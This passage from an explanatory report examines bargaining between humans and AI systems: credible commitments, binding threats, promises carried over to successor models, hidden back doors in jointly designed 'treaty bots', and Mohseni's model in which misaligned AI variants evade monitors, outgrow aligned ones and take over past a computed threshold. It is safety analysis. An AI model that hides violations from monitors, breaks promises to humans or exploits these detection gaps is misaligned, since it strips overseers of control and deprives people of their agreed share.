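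Negotiating can also reveal the information that a party's position depends on. This problem kept Japan from explaining its war plans to Russia in 1904. A system that explained how it might escape human control would help its developers block the plan, and developers who described their safeguards would help the system get around them. One proposal is for each side to build a delegate and have the two delegates exchange secrets inside a sealed computer. The delegates would publish only the agreed terms, and the two sides would then destroy the computer. Even the terms would reveal something, since a system that accepted very little probably had poor odds of escaping.

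Humans have trouble binding themselves too. A company can promise computing time to one of its own models, but it cannot promise a share of the world's resources on everyone else's behalf. Small deals would be easier to keep and might build a record of kept promises. For example, a company could pay into a trust that served a model's interests after the model was replaced. But that record would be weaker evidence that a party would keep a promise it could gain much more by breaking.

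### How commitments could also hurt humans

Anyone who can make binding promises can also make binding threats. DiGiovanni, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, models two AI systems that can each commit to a bargaining program, a procedure whose demands depend on what the other's program would do. One system might commit to demanding everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise to accepting no less than half and fighting if they disagree.

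Before bargaining starts, each system decides what to commit to and how much to learn about the other's commitments. If a system cannot yet make the commitment it wants, its opponent might try to get ahead by locking in a high demand. The first system can refuse to receive information to show that such a demand would not influence it. But the opponent can do the same, and the two may end up locked into incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70% of the same resource.

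In DiGiovanni's model, all commitments are fully credible and both parties are AI systems. It therefore shows what commitments could do if they worked, but does not establish that an AI side could make a commitment humans could trust. If AI systems learned to bind themselves and humans did not, the AI side could make a final demand that it could not withdraw, which would push humans to the bottom of the bargaining range.

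Past agreements might provide some protection if they set a precedent. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who repeatedly divide a prize. Each player can accept a small loss to commit to a demand, and incompatible demands destroy that round's prize. If each division becomes the default for the next round, very patient players can settle into demanding half each in almost every round. If the default instead changes for reasons outside the players' control, any player who commits demands the whole prize.

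But Pei's two players always have equal power to destroy the prize, and each defends the precedent through its ability to impose losses when they disagree. Humans who could no longer impose such losses could not defend the precedent this way.

### Whether a promise binds the next generation

The AI system that makes a promise may no longer exist when the promise is due. At present developers decide the next model's goals, so a promise from one model binds its successor only if the developers train the successor to keep it. Once AI systems train their own successors, the promise will last only if those systems choose to pass it on.

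DiGiovanni suggests that a system could commit itself partly by handing its future bargaining to a successor trained in a particular way. Two parties could also train a successor jointly and negotiate its rules. Assadi discusses a similar idea, a "treaty bot" that the parties to an agreement would design together to enforce it. One party might hide a back door in the bot that a less sophisticated party might not be able to find. In an agreement with stronger AI systems, humans would be the less sophisticated party.

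Even small errors would add up over many generations. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the promise on intact, the promise would have a 60% chance of surviving ten generations and an 8% chance of surviving fifty.

Some legal obligations stay with a property when its owner changes. For example, a new owner of a mortgaged house cannot ignore the mortgage. Likewise, the owner of a data centre could owe a fixed part of its output to a human fund, whichever AI system ran the centre. Nobody would then need to preserve a promise in each new model, but someone would still have to collect the fund's share.

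### Why systems that break the terms might spread

AI systems that kept their promises to humans might grow more slowly than systems that broke them. Mohseni models the AI side as many variants, each of which grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned variants leave humans a share h, and misaligned variants leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources.

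For each unit of resources, an aligned variant keeps 1 − h and a misaligned one keeps 1 − qσ on average. The misaligned variants therefore spread whenever:

qσ < h

To keep misaligned variants from outgrowing aligned ones, the expected sanction has to be at least as large as the share that aligned variants give up. Suppose humans hold a tenth of the resources (h = 0.1), and monitors catch 30% of misaligned variants and take half of what those variants have. The expected sanction is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so a misaligned variant keeps 0.85 on average, while an aligned one keeps 0.9 and grows faster.

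If misaligned variants become better at hiding and monitors catch only 10% of them, the expected sanction falls to 0.05. Misaligned variants then keep 0.95, so their numbers relative to aligned ones grow by a factor of 0.95/0.9, or about 1.056, each round. Starting from 1% of the AI population, they would make up half of it after 85 rounds, or about seven years if a round lasted a month.

The problem is worse if the monitors come from the same AI population. As misaligned variants spread, fewer aligned systems remain to catch them. The detection rate is q when every monitor is aligned, and it falls in proportion to the aligned share of the population. Once the misaligned share passes 1 − h/(qσ), misaligned variants take over.

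| Detection rate when all monitors are aligned (q) | Fraction taken (σ) | Expected sanction | Misaligned share beyond which they take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 0.30 | 67% |
| 30% | 50% | 0.15 | 33% |
| 22% | 50% | 0.11 | 9% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.05 | Any share |

Early terms that give humans a larger share would be harder to keep because they need stricter enforcement. Monitors can take at most everything a variant has, so σ is at most 1. Even if they confiscated everything, they would have to catch at least 40% of violators to protect a human share of 0.4, compared with 2% for a share of 0.02.

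One well-aligned system would not make up for the others. If it gave humans more to replace what other systems withheld, it would keep less and grow more slowly. Mohseni proves that if systems grow this way and even one system with some resources cares too little about humans, the human share eventually falls to or below the needed share.

Mohseni also simulated AI systems moving from dependence on humans to independence. Average human wellbeing fell below its pre-AI level three-quarters of the way through the transition when the mix of variants was fixed, and less than a third of the way through when selection among variants was fast. The exact timing depends on the parameters Mohseni chose, including a detection rate that falls as AI systems become more capable.

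These results assume that keeping more resources helps a variant spread. Today developers decide which models to copy, and customers decide which ones to pay for, so a model that visibly robbed people would probably lose customers and stop being copied. Mohseni counts such losses as sanctions. Property rights would make the assumption more realistic, because an AI system with its own money could buy hardware and run more copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein's ban on unsupervised copying would weaken the link between resources and spread for as long as someone could enforce the ban.

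Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, which would remove the tipping point. Human inspectors would qualify, but they might miss violations by systems much more capable than themselves. If they relied on AI tools, they would have to make sure the tools did not share the inspected systems' goals.
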